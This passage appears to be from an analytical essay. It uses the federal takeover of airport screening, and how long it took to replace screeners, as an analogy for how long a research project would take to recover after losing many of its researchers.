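The law required screeners to be citizens, which excluded many experienced workers, including most of the staff at San Francisco's airport. The agency could replace them because a new screener needed only 40 hours in a classroom and 60 hours of training on the job. Turnover at many large airports had exceeded 100 percent a year before the takeover, so replacing screeners lost little tacit knowledge. Federal control did not clearly improve screening. In 2004 the acting inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that federal screeners and the private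 ones still working at five test airports performed about equally poorly.

The government needed a full year to replace a workforce whose members could be trained in three weeks, even with strong public support and almost no limit on spending. The railroads, whose managers and workers mostly stayed, recovered in less than half that time. A project that drove away a large share of its researchers would need people with years of experience, most of whom would already have turned it down. Twelve months may therefore be too low an upper limit for the hostile case.
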